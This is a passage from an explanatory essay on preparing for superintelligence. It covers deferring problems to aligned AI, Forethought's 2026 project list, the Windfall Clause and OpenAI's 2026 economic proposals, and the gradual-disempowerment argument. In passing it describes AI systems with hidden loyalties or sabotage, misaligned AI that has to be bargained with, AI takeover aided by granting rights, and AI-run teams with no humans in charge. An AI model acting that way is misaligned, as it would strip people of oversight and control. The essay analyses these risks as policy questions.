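The follower is never more than one unit of time behind. At *t* = 2 it has exactly what the leader had at *t* = 1. But by then the leader is 150 times larger, and could presumably outspend the follower on anything, including armies.

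This is a toy model, and its conclusion might not hold. The follower might copy the leader's technology and close the gap in time, the two might trade, or the leader might run short of land or energy and slow down first. But the model shows why a head start of a few months could matter more than it ever has, and why people who want to limit such a lead would need to act while it is still small.

### When a problem can wait

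Deferral means leaving a problem for aligned superintelligence to solve instead of working on it now. MacAskill and Moorhouse think deferral is often right. For instance, if AI will soon find far more drug candidates than people can, there is little point in searching for more by hand today.

They list reasons against deferral, and these can be turned round into three conditions for it. A problem can wait if:

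- it arises only after there is a superintelligence that can help with it;
- no good chance to deal with it disappears before then;
- the people in charge can get superintelligent help, ask for it and act on it.

The first condition fails if less advanced AI can already do the damage. AI might distort public debate before anyone has AI that can help deal with the problem. People might also use moderately capable AI to take over a country or a company. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might not undo this later, because the people who seized power would be giving it instructions.

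The second can fail in several ways. Early rules set precedents, as may be happening now with norms for autonomous weapons. Some things take years, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing the people at the top of governments and companies. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, because a country that has already won has no reason to sign. In principle, the United States and China could agree today that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would rather be sure of 20 percent of the world's power and resources than have a 20 percent chance of all of them.

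Such a bargain might become impossible well before anyone wins. Suppose the winner must give the loser a fifth of everything, and each country values its share of the total at the square root of that share, so the first fifth is worth more to it than the last. A country with an even chance of winning values the bargain at 0.67 and the race without it at 0.50, so it signs. If its chance rises to 90 percent, the bargain is worth 0.85 and the race 0.90, so it refuses. On these numbers, the bargain fails once either side is more than about 81 percent sure of winning.

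The treaty would be hard to enforce, because the winning country might be strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible promises of this kind are very hard to make. They hope AI could help, for example if both countries built automated armies that verifiably could not break the treaty.

The third condition concerns people more than machines. When the paper came out, civil servants who handle sensitive matters in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best AI models. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to adopt AI advice much faster than governments, which have stricter rules on privacy and purchasing. Access alone would not be enough. Politicians can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty. They might follow a superintelligence only when they like its answer, or they might prefer one that flatters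 them.

### Three problems put to the test

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. It might one day make medicines and computer chips, but also weapons such as artificial viruses. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to come late in the technology explosion, and there is no obvious opportunity to control it that will soon be lost. Governments would have strong reasons to ask a superintelligence for a defence. So this problem can mostly wait, though MacAskill and Moorhouse would like a few people to become experts in case it affects something more urgent. Preparing for engineered diseases can't wait, because they could arrive early and stockpiling protective equipment takes time.

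Digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or otherwise matter morally, are a harder case. The reason to defer the problem is that nobody knows what makes a being conscious, and a superintelligence might work it out. But companies will probably create AI systems in vast numbers before then, some of them built to seem as human as possible. Their owners will have money at stake in the answer and could train the systems to deny having feelings, whatever the truth, which would make even a superintelligence's reports about itself unreliable.

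Granting digital minds rights immediately would be risky. If every copy of a digital mind had a vote, whichever mind copied itself fastest would win elections. Generous rights could also make it easier for AI to take over. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore prioritize research and modest rules, such as requiring that conscious systems be able to refuse a task for good reason or ask to leave their situation. Fully deciding what rights digital minds should have can wait, but people need to avoid settling the question by accident in the meantime.

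Space governance may be urgent, even though nobody is about to settle another star and it looks like the easiest of the three to postpone. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever first built self-reproducing industry beyond Earth could come to dominate everyone else without using force. Expansion to other stars may follow soon after. Sending out ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 percent of the speed of light would require a minimum of less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. If settled star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, the first division of the galaxy could be permanent.

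They also saw an opportunity in the major new agreements on outer space that they expected by about 2027, based mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years largely unchanged.

International negotiations over space have not gone well so far. The United Nations committee on outer space (COPUOS) now has 110 member states and decides only by unanimous agreement. At its June 2026 session, it could not agree to hold a space summit in 2027 (Martinez 2026, *COPUOS at a turning point*). It also failed to adopt a report of the meeting, which left it without an agreed agenda for the following year.

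A smaller effort continues at the United Nations. *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* describes a plan for up to six extra meetings on the use of space resources, to reach consensus by 2027. They would produce a set of "initial recommended principles", much weaker than a treaty.

This evidence weakens the claim that 2027 is a special opportunity, but it supports the claim that treaties take too long to leave until the last moment. Deciding how to share out the galaxy can wait under the same test, because a superintelligence could help with it. Forethought has since explored using superintelligent surveillance on every probe to keep order there. But there first has to be an agreement that nobody launches until that discussion has taken place. Agreeing to wait requires much less foresight than writing a constitution for space, and it leaves open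 how the galaxy should be shared.

### What later AI could not repair

The formula from the first section, *p* × (*G*₁ − *G*₀), leaves all this inside the difference between a prepared and an unprepared success. It can be taken apart as follows, though this too is only an illustration and does not come from MacAskill and Moorhouse:

value of preparing = *p* × *D* × *u*

As before, *p* is the probability of success. *D* is how much worse success would be, on average, if nobody had prepared and later AI repaired none of the damage. The new factor, *u*, is the share of that damage later AI could not repair. It is close to 0 for atomically precise manufacturing, and may be close to 1 for a bargain that can be made only before anyone has won.

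The three conditions for deferral give a way to estimate *u*. Let *a* be the chance that the damage comes before help does, *b* the chance that the opportunity has gone by then, and *c* the chance that those in charge do not ask or do not listen. Any one of these is enough to prevent a repair, so if they are independent:

*u* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

If each chance is only 0.2, *u* is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, so someone who is fairly confident on every point should still expect about half the damage to remain. This assumes the chances are independent, which they probably aren't, since people who have seized power are also unlikely to ask how to give it back. If they overlapped completely, *u* would be only 0.2.

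The earlier example was a law on who may direct the first superintelligence, with *p* at 0.3 and a gain of 0.05. It assumed that later AI could supply none of that gain, so *u* was 1 and the law was worth about 0.015. If *u* is 0.49, the law is worth about 0.007, which is still more than the roughly 0.005 from alignment research that raises *p* by one percentage point. The two are equal when *u* is about 0.35. Preparing can therefore be worthwhile even if AI will fix most of what goes wrong.

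### Why not leave almost everything?

A defender of deferral can use the paper's own numbers to argue against it. If a thousand people spent the next ten years preparing, they would do 10,000 years of work. Once AI matches the world's roughly ten million human researchers, it could do the same amount of work in about nine hours. A more dramatic intelligence explosion would make today's thinking worth even less by comparison.

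Today's thinking may also be wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves write that many of the last century's challenges were not remotely foreseeable in 1925, even for someone trying hard. If early rules last, their mistakes will last too, so a space treaty written by people who misunderstand space could be worse than none. An aligned superintelligence would presumably raise neglected problems without being asked. Work on asteroid law also takes capable people away from alignment, which has to succeed for the other work to matter.

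These are good arguments for deferring research, but much weaker ones for deferring work on promises, trust and positions of power. A superintelligence could draft an excellent treaty in a second, but it could not make the winner of a race want to sign it. Nine hours of AI work will not give a president years of experience in using AI advice. Anyone who expects AI to fix everything is assuming, in addition to alignment, that well-meaning people will control the AI and listen to it, and Carlsmith's definition of success includes neither assumption.

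As for foresight, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparations that don't need much of it. Some improve decisions in general, such as letting officials use the best models. Others take effect only if a trigger is reached, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, or the space economy growing to 1 percent of the size of Earth's. These cost little if the explosion never comes. Temporary rules have a similar advantage, because they postpone a choice without making it. (MacAskill later turned keeping good options open into an aim in its own right, which he calls viatopia.)

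This reply seems right, but it supports work on fewer problems than the list of challenges suggests. It gives the strongest support to work on deciding who will hold power, making bargains while they are still possible, and getting good advice to the people who need it. It gives much weaker support to seeking detailed answers about digital minds or distant galaxies. MacAskill summed up his view to 80,000 Hours by saying that deferral is right "in many cases, but not in all".

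One of the paper's proposals also depends heavily on the success assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to slow the intelligence explosion, and they suggest starting it sooner as one way to do this. If researchers improve algorithms now, there will be fewer easy improvements left when AI takes over the research, so the fastest period will be less extreme. That might be sensible if alignment is going to work, but if it isn't ready, starting sooner gives people less time to prevent a takeover.

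### Forethought's eight projects

In March 2026, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* turned this kind of reasoning into a list of things that someone could set up. In rough order of enthusiasm, they are:

1. An independent organisation to test the character of AI systems, for instance whether they are honest and whether they refuse to help with a power grab. It would compare their behaviour with the rules their makers publish.
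2. Better AI for "macrostrategy", or reasoning about humanity's largest choices. Having it even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal, and the people doing this should be willing to spend well over $100 million on running the models.
3. An organisation to check AI systems for sabotage and hidden loyalties.
4. A broker for deals with AI systems that may be misaligned, which would reward them for admitting it and helping to fix the problem.
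5. Tools for better public reasoning, such as a system that scores public figures on whether their predictions came true.
6. Tools for cooperation, such as AI that can confirm that a country is keeping to a treaty without revealing its secrets.
7. An institute for space governance.
8. A coalition of machine learning researchers who would act together if AI companies crossed certain lines.

Most of these aim to improve how people will make decisions rather than settle the decisions in advance, which fits the stronger half of the argument against deferral. The fourth differs from the rest because it deals with AI that is not aligned, so it is more a way of reaching success than of preparing for it.

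Space was one of two subjects that the 2025 paper singled out for specific action, but in 2026 it ranks seventh of eight priorities. Forethought is "much less confident" that it matters yet, because it might become important only late in an intelligence explosion. The organisation was still funding a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars to find out. It also notes that the whole space industry seems to spend only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small institute could have some influence. Its tentative ideas include banning interstellar travel until a date such as 2100, and sharing the solar system's resources among everyone alive, with some held back for future generations.

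The coalition comes last, although it has perhaps the clearest deadline. Technical staff are hard to replace, which gives them influence over AI companies, but Forethought expects them to lose most of that influence once AI can do AI research by itself. The conditions Forethought suggests are deliberately mild. Members might agree to work on a government project only if its AI had to follow the law and refuse to help with blatant power grabs, and outsiders could check that it did.

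## Who receives the income: the Windfall Clause and OpenAI's 2026 proposals

If safe AI can do most paid work, most of the money employers now spend on wages will go to whoever owns the AI, unless a law or a promise directs it elsewhere. Amodei expects this to happen eventually but says little about what would replace wages. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors published in 2020, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. OpenAI's April 2026 list of policy ideas includes a national investment fund, higher taxes on capital and a shorter working week.

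### When wages fall, hold or rise

A small model shows what the outcome depends on. Let *L* be the number of human workers and *M* the number of AI workers, each able to do whatever a person does. *K* is the other capital that production needs, such as factories and vehicles. Output is

*Y* = *K*^(1/3) × (*L* + *M*)^(2/3)

Without AI, these exponents give workers two thirds of all income, which is roughly what they have received in rich countries. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker adds to output. Here that depends on *K* ÷ (*L* + *M*), the amount of other capital per worker, human or artificial. Suppose that AI makes the total workforce eight times as large:

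| Other capital | Output | Human wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Unchanged | 4 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 8 times as much | 8 | 1 | 8% |
| 64 times as much | 16 | 2 | 8% |

People's share of income falls to 8 percent in every case, because they are now an eighth of the workforce. Whether they are poorer depends on how fast the other capital grows.

The last row of the table is hard to reach. An investor will spend the next dollar on a factory or on more AI workers, whichever earns more. If nothing else limits that choice, the human wage is proportional to the cube root of the cost of an AI worker relative to other capital. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a model of any given ability gets about ten times cheaper to run each year. If the relative cost of an AI worker fell that fast for three years, the wage would drop to a tenth of its earlier level.

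The model leaves out two things that could keep wages from falling. AI might invent technology that makes every kind of input more productive, including human work. Some tasks might also stay human, perhaps because customers insist on a human nurse or priest. If a fifth of all spending still went to such work while output grew eightfold, workers' total earnings would be 2.4 times as high as before, even though their share of income would have fallen from 67 percent to 20 percent.

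The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built a fuller model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide work into tasks of differing complexity, and AI takes over the simple ones first. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can get, and automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. In between, Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. Automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable, but displaced workers also crowd into the remaining tasks, so wages can start falling well before AI can do everything. Resources in fixed supply, such as land, make the decline worse.

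In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect pay for work with measurable results to fall toward the cost of the computing power that could do it, however prestigious the work used to be. The money would move to what stays scarce, above all checking what AI has done and accepting liability when it goes wrong. They worry that this won't last, because people learn to check work by doing it in junior jobs, which AI is taking over.

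If superintelligent AI is built safely, even less of this work would be left for people. Catalini and colleagues think people have to check AI systems' work because the systems share blind spots, so having them check one another would create false confidence. But people who had an aligned superintelligence, and good reason to trust it, would need much less human checking. Someone would still have to bear the liability, but that takes money more than skill, so the income from it could go to insurers and their shareholders.

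### How the Windfall Clause works

The Windfall Clause is for the case in which one company, or a few, end up with a large part of the world's income. A company that signs it commits to give away a rising share of its profits once they pass a level that no company could plausibly reach without transformative AI. The thresholds are fractions of world output, so they grow with the economy. O'Keefe and his co-authors offer a set of illustrative bands, which work like income tax brackets. The right-hand column applies them to a company that earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is a round $100 trillion:

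| Profits as a share of world output | Share given away | Payment on $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $100 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion on the next $900 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $800 billion on the remaining $4 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, as profits stop at 5% |

The company would owe $809 billion, about 16 percent of its profits, or nearly $100 for every person alive. At present the clause would cost companies almost nothing. Saudi Aramco made $161 billion in 2022, among the largest profits in history, and would have owed about $600 million under these bands.

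Because of the bands, the amount owed also depends heavily on how many companies share the windfall. A single company earning $5 trillion would owe $809 billion, but ten companies earning $500 billion each would owe $4 billion apiece, or $40 billion in total. Competition might pass some of the gains on to customers through lower prices, but it would not restore anyone's wages. The clause is designed for a windfall that goes to one very large company, and it does little about a general shift of income from workers to shareholders.

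### Why companies should promise early

A company is more likely to agree to share a windfall before it knows whether it will earn one. While it probably won't ever earn $5 trillion a year, it may sign for the sake of goodwill from governments, employees and the public, but once it earns that much, it has little reason to give up $809 billion of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to a bargain between the United States and China. The timing also matters legally, because directors have to be able to justify to shareholders what the company gives away. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that American corporate law gives directors enough room to sign, since the benefits come now and the cost is remote.

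But as a share of the windfall, the promise costs just as much beforehand. A company with a 5 percent chance of earning $5 trillion has expected profits of $250 billion and signs away an expected $40 billion, again 16 percent. The promise looks cheap in advance mainly because investors hardly count on such an outcome, which was a reasonable description of 2020. By 2026, investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. They presumably now count on extraordinary profits, so signing would cost more than it did in 2020.

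### Enforcement, evasion and who decides

A company could sign the Windfall Clause, earn windfall profits and then refuse to pay. A court could order it to pay, but a company with 5 percent of the world's income could afford a very long lawsuit, or might persuade a government to change the law.

OpenAI's history is the nearest thing to a test of whether a promise to share a windfall will hold. In 2019 it capped what its first investors could earn at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit instead received about a quarter of the shares, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The exchange may turn out well for the nonprofit, but it suggests that people can renegotiate such a promise just when the windfall starts to look possible.

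Evasion would be easier than open refusal. A company could move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, though careful drafting might prevent this. It could also avoid making a profit by reinvesting everything it earned. During an intelligence explosion, the best use of a dollar would probably be to buy more chips, so a company might do this for years and owe nothing while it became the most powerful organisation on Earth. A promise of shares is harder to evade this way, because the shares gain value whether or not the company reports a profit.

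Somebody also has to decide how to spend the money. The people running a clause that paid out $809 billion a year would control more money than most governments do, and nobody would have elected them. O'Keefe and his co-authors see the need for legitimate and accountable management but leave the details open. Anthropic and OpenAI have yet to resolve how transparent their own plans will be or who will choose the beneficiaries, Boston 25 News reports.

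### What OpenAI proposed in April 2026

OpenAI published its 13-page paper on 6 April 2026. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest people even when they have AI to help them, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI calls for sweeping economic reforms amid rapid growth of artificial intelligence* (2026). The company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists nine ideas for managing risks, including plans for containing dangerous systems, so OpenAI does not take safety for granted. The other eleven are about the economy, and people would need most of them even if every AI system were safe.

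The most ambitious proposal is the Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the paper doesn't specify where the fund's money would come from. OpenAI leaves that for policymakers and AI companies to work out together. Altman had suggested an answer in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. A fund that kept all its shares would own more than a fifth of each company after ten years. The essay also proposes a similar tax on privately held land, which is sensible if land is one of the few things AI can't make cheaper.

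OpenAI also wants to move taxation from work to capital, because governments that depend on taxing wages will lose revenue as wages shrink. According to Fortune (2026), its options are higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", corporate income and lasting returns from AI, and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor". It proposes no rates. If only one country raised these taxes, it might drive investment abroad, since data centres can be built almost anywhere.

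For people who still have jobs, OpenAI proposes an "efficiency dividend", which would turn productivity gains into better pay, better benefits or shorter hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) lists a four-day week among the proposals. The *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, a document from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, had already called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Going from 40 hours to 32 on the same pay raises the cost of each hour by 25 percent, which employers can afford if workers using AI produce 25 percent more per hour. But the policy makes no sense once AI can do the job alone, because the higher hourly cost then gives employers another reason to stop hiring people. A shorter week therefore suits the early part of the transition, with the public wealth fund better suited to the later part.

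OpenAI's safety nets would automatically provide more cash, training and wage insurance once disruption passed a set threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend similar triggered measures.

OpenAI's fund differs most from the Windfall Clause in who benefits. The Windfall Clause is meant to help humanity at large, while OpenAI's fund is for citizens, which in practice means Americans. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose a job to an American AI system and receive nothing from the fund.

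### Has anyone adopted any of it?

There is no sign that Congress had enacted a wealth fund, a tax on automated labour or a shorter working week by early December 2026, and no leading AI company appears to have signed the Windfall Clause as drafted. OpenAI reported in its June update to *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants. Of these proposals, the wealth fund has advanced furthest, in several versions that differ mostly in how much the companies would give up.

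In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the biggest AI companies (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a first dividend of 5 percent would pay everyone in the United States $1,000, according to an estimate reported in McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). Shared among everyone on Earth, the same dividend would come to about $43 each. The bill could face constitutional challenges, according to a congressional report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

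The Trump administration has discussed something milder, in which companies would hand over shares voluntarily. By July OpenAI was in talks about giving up 5 percent, for a fund modelled on the one that pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil, according to Mint's *U.S. Govt May Get 5% Stake In OpenAI*. (Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, also includes a citizen's dividend.)

Anthropic announced its own fund in October, subject to shareholders' approval. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund would start with 5 percent of the company's shares, and that the board could add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. This is the closest any company has come to the Windfall Clause, since the share given away can rise with success. If Anthropic became ten times as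 valuable, the fund could reach 15 percent if each step were 50 percent above the last, or 41 percent if each step were 50 percent of the original baseline. In both cases the board would decide whether to make the increases, and a windfall clause is supposed to remove that discretion.

The November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) says it is still unclear what shape their AI policy will take. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) points out that Congress can act fast in an emergency, as it did with the bank bailout of 2008 and pandemic relief in 2020. Both of those laws handed money out, and taking a large stake from the world's richest companies would be much harder, especially once they had become several times richer. If a fund is a good idea at all, this is a strong reason to set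 it up early.

### Doubts about the motives and the method

Some critics question the companies' motives. Salvaggio (2026) reads OpenAI's paper as promotion by a company that faces more competition and is preparing to go public. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A self-serving proposal can still be right, but Zuckerman's suspicion also points to a flaw in the design, because a government that owns part of an AI company earns less whenever it restrains that company. Critics cited by Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, warn of this conflict between the government's roles as shareholder and regulator. If the public received a dividend, every voter would share the conflict. A fund that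 held a small stake in every company in the economy would reduce it.

*Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026), a free-market critique, praises OpenAI's deregulatory ideas but rejects its redistributive proposals as old policies that have already failed. Past failures are weaker evidence here than usual, because those policies were tried in economies where most adults could earn a living by working.

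Money may also be the wrong remedy for part of what people lose. A standard theorem in economics holds that, under certain conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. Perrier (2026) argues in *Post-AGI Economies* that advanced AI could break those conditions, for instance if people lose forms of autonomy that no quantity of goods can make up for. A dividend that replaced people's wages would not restore the political influence they may lose along with their work.

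### Economists who expect new jobs

Many economists doubt that mass displacement will happen. They expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as in past transitions such as the Industrial Revolution. Some low estimates have AI adding only a few percent to output over a decade. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace much of the disagreement to different assumptions. Most economists, unlike AI researchers, do not anticipate AGI, and the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models.

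The sceptics may be right about the next ten years, in which case a fund set up now would pay small dividends and do little harm. But their historical argument doesn't carry over easily to superintelligence. Displaced weavers found other work because machines could not do it, whereas a system that can do roughly any intellectual task can do most of the new jobs too. Their argument that people may go on paying for human company, care and performance still holds. Nobody knows how large a share of spending that would be, and in the arithmetic above, whether total wages rise or collapse depends on this share.

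### Critics who reject the growth itself

O'Neill and his co-authors belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. The school argues that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that growth in rich countries is slowing anyway. O'Neill and his co-authors therefore think that very fast AI-driven growth could be an environmental catastrophe even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted, and that greater efficiency would not prevent this because people respond to cheaper production by producing more. They would rather cap resource use, treat AI as a commons and build tools instead of autonomous agents.

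Russell calculates that raising everyone to a respectable living standard would multiply world output by about ten. If each dollar of output still used as many resources as it does today, resource use would also rise tenfold. A superintelligence might find ways to produce far more with far less, but O'Neill and colleagues are right that nobody should assume it. Their argument is weaker against growth in poor countries, where billions of people still can't meet their essential needs. The post-growth school mostly limits its criticism to rich countries.

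The school accepts redistribution. O'Neill and his co-authors think a wealth tax and a basic income will be necessary if AI replaces most human work. Their resource caps would make the need more urgent, because capping a resource makes it scarcer and more expensive, and the extra income goes to whoever holds the right to use it. People without wages would be worse off than under unlimited growth if companies held those rights, but the public could instead hold them and rent them out to pay for a dividend, much as oil revenue does in Alaska.

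## How people could lose influence to AI that does as it is told

A public dividend can replace wages only while someone keeps paying it. Governments now have practical reasons to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, because citizens do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove those reasons. People would then slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps forever, even if no AI revolted.

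The paper grants a good deal of success, though not all of it. No AI system seizes power, and most systems do what their operators ask. The authors do not assume that the operators are wise, or that any AI looks after humanity as a whole. In Carlsmith's terms, Safety could hold throughout, because people hand over their companies and ministries voluntarily. (Some defenders would rather not grant even this much. They expect alignment to stay partial and expensive for a long time, which would give careless operators an advantage. That makes the danger greater, but then it is no longer a danger that comes with success.)

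### The argument step by step

1. Companies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and need at least some of their consent.
2. AI gradually supplies the same work and thought more cheaply, so this dependence weakens.
3. Competition punishes anyone who holds back. A company that keeps people in its decisions is slower than a rival that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from other states.
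4. People keep formal controls such as votes and consumer choice, but they have less money and leverage to back them up.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Money buys political influence and media, laws decide which businesses prosper, and culture affects what people expect of both.
6. Past some point, people can't recover their influence even if they want to.

The first step includes the word "partly" because governments also look after people who will never work or pay tax, and some do it out of decency or habit. The argument depends only on these motives being too weak on their own to sustain that care under competition, once the practical reasons for it are gone.

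*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that people are disempowered when they have lost effective influence over important decisions and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. The second condition distinguishes disempowerment from ordinary reliance on machines. If a country let AI decide its court cases for twenty years and then went back to human judges, it would not meet the test. A country that kept its judges only to sign whatever the AI wrote might meet it, if nobody was left who could decide cases without the AI.

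### A state that lives on AI profits

The small wage model from the previous section can show what a state would stop needing. In one version, AI makes the workforce eight times as large, other capital grows to match, and human wages stay the same. Suppose that the state takes 30 percent of all income:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 8 |
| State revenue | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| Revenue from workers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
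| Output if every person stops working | 0 | 7.3 |

No worker is poorer, and the state is eight times richer. But a general strike, which would once have stopped the whole economy, now cuts output by less than a tenth.

Officials in such a state would have different incentives. An education minister could once argue that schools pay for themselves through later taxes, but a data centre would now bring a better return. The treasury would depend on a few AI companies, so officials would give them the land and electricity they ask for, making both more expensive for everyone else.

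The change then reaches culture, where the state and the companies have the money and tools to influence what people read and watch. Little of this material has to be propaganda. If people spend their evenings enjoying AI entertainment and AI companions, fewer will go to union or party meetings, and those who object will find it harder to organise.

This weakens citizens' check on the state. Elections still take place, but protests pose very little threat to the government, and automated police do not refuse orders. At each stage, someone chooses the cheaper or more popular option, and the AI does as it is told.

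Oil states are the closest real comparison. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use by the token (roughly, a piece of a word), attributes poverty in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to governments that don't need to look after their citizens. This is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for generous public services. Those two countries suggest instead that people can be comfortable without having much say in government. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a settled democracy before it found oil, which is a reason to strengthen institutions early. Oil states have all still needed human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace, so AI would test these institutions harder than oil has.

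The token tax is supposed to become law before governments lose interest in their citizens. It could fund a dividend, but it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, which is what causes governments to lose interest. A public wealth fund has the same weakness if politicians control it. Citizens would have somewhat more leverage if they held the shares in their own names than if the treasury paid them.

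### Wouldn't an aligned AI warn people?

Many alignment researchers are not persuaded. They argue that people with capable AI that serves their interests could ask it what would happen under any proposed arrangement, and would choose something else if they learned they would lose all their power. This wouldn't require much goodwill or cooperation, because self-interest would be enough to make a board of directors, for example, want to keep its power.

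Defenders of the argument reply that people may not ask their AI for advice, or may not like the answer. If someone prefers to avoid conflict, their AI could follow that preference even when it leads to a bad outcome. An official's AI might conclude that only drastic reform of the government would help, but decline to assist because its rules forbid it to destabilise the state. Even powerful people have less freedom than they appear to, since a chief executive who puts human control ahead of growth may soon be replaced by someone who puts growth first.

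One defender makes the point about competition with two rival teams of people and AI. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. The defender expects A to win, with no people in charge of it. A critic answers that B's AI can do everything A's AI does and let B's people decide later how to use the proceeds, so B should lose almost nothing. (Alignment researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption.)

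The disagreement is about the third step, particularly whether human control reduces a team's resources once or slows its growth every year. Suppose the teams start with equal resources. If B loses a tenth of its resources once, perhaps by taking a few months to make its AI trustworthy, and then grows as fast as A, it will always have 47 percent of the total. If instead A grows by 22 percent a year and B by 20 percent, B will have 30 percent of the total after 50 years and less than 4 percent after 200.

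Waiting for a committee to approve every decision continually slows a team down. The team loses much less time if people settle only the large questions about what the resources are for, which are seldom urgent. This seems to support the critics, at least where people can safely leave the rest to AI.

Four of the paper's authors organised a workshop on society after AGI in July 2025, where speakers argued over the same step. Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts", who want to use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. According to an attendee's notes (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*), the disadvantages Carlsmith considered include the extra time and money that aligned AI may take, and the limits that come with having values, such as refusing to do certain things however useful they are. Better alignment techniques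 could reduce the extra time and money, but not the disadvantage of refusing to do useful things.

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued from history that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a game-theoretic argument that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which they maintain welfare. If Patell is right, two AI powers may treat their citizens better than one would expect from theories of competition. But the states may not reach that equilibrium, and the argument does not cover more than two states.

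### Property and votes

Critics also point out that people would still own property. A company run by AI has shareholders, who receive its profits and can vote on how it is run. If AI systems can't own property or vote, all wealth and votes belong to people. On this view, power might end up with a few people, but humanity as a whole would not lose it.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, answered with examples from history in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but got little of the enormous new wealth it created. Kings started out with absolute power and became figureheads.

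The comparison fits some owners better than others. Aristocrats and kings lost out to other people, though many stayed rich. Someone whose wealth is a house and a pension invested in older industries could well be in the aristocrats' position, but the owners of AI companies look more like the factory owners who overtook the aristocrats.

The fourth step depends on whether legal ownership still gives control when owners no longer understand what they own. Critics note that most shareholders already know very little about their companies and get paid anyway. But shareholders rely on courts and police to enforce their claims, and on other people to notice fraud. One of the paper's authors expects the rule against AI systems having legal rights to be important and to be among the first safeguards to fail. Once AI systems could own companies, people would no longer receive all income.

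The cost of supporting people is a weaker reason for pessimism than it may appear. Giving everyone today's average standard of living takes all of today's output, but it would take only 1 percent of the output of an economy a hundred times as large. The dangerous period is probably before the economy has grown that much, when people are no longer needed but are still expensive to support.

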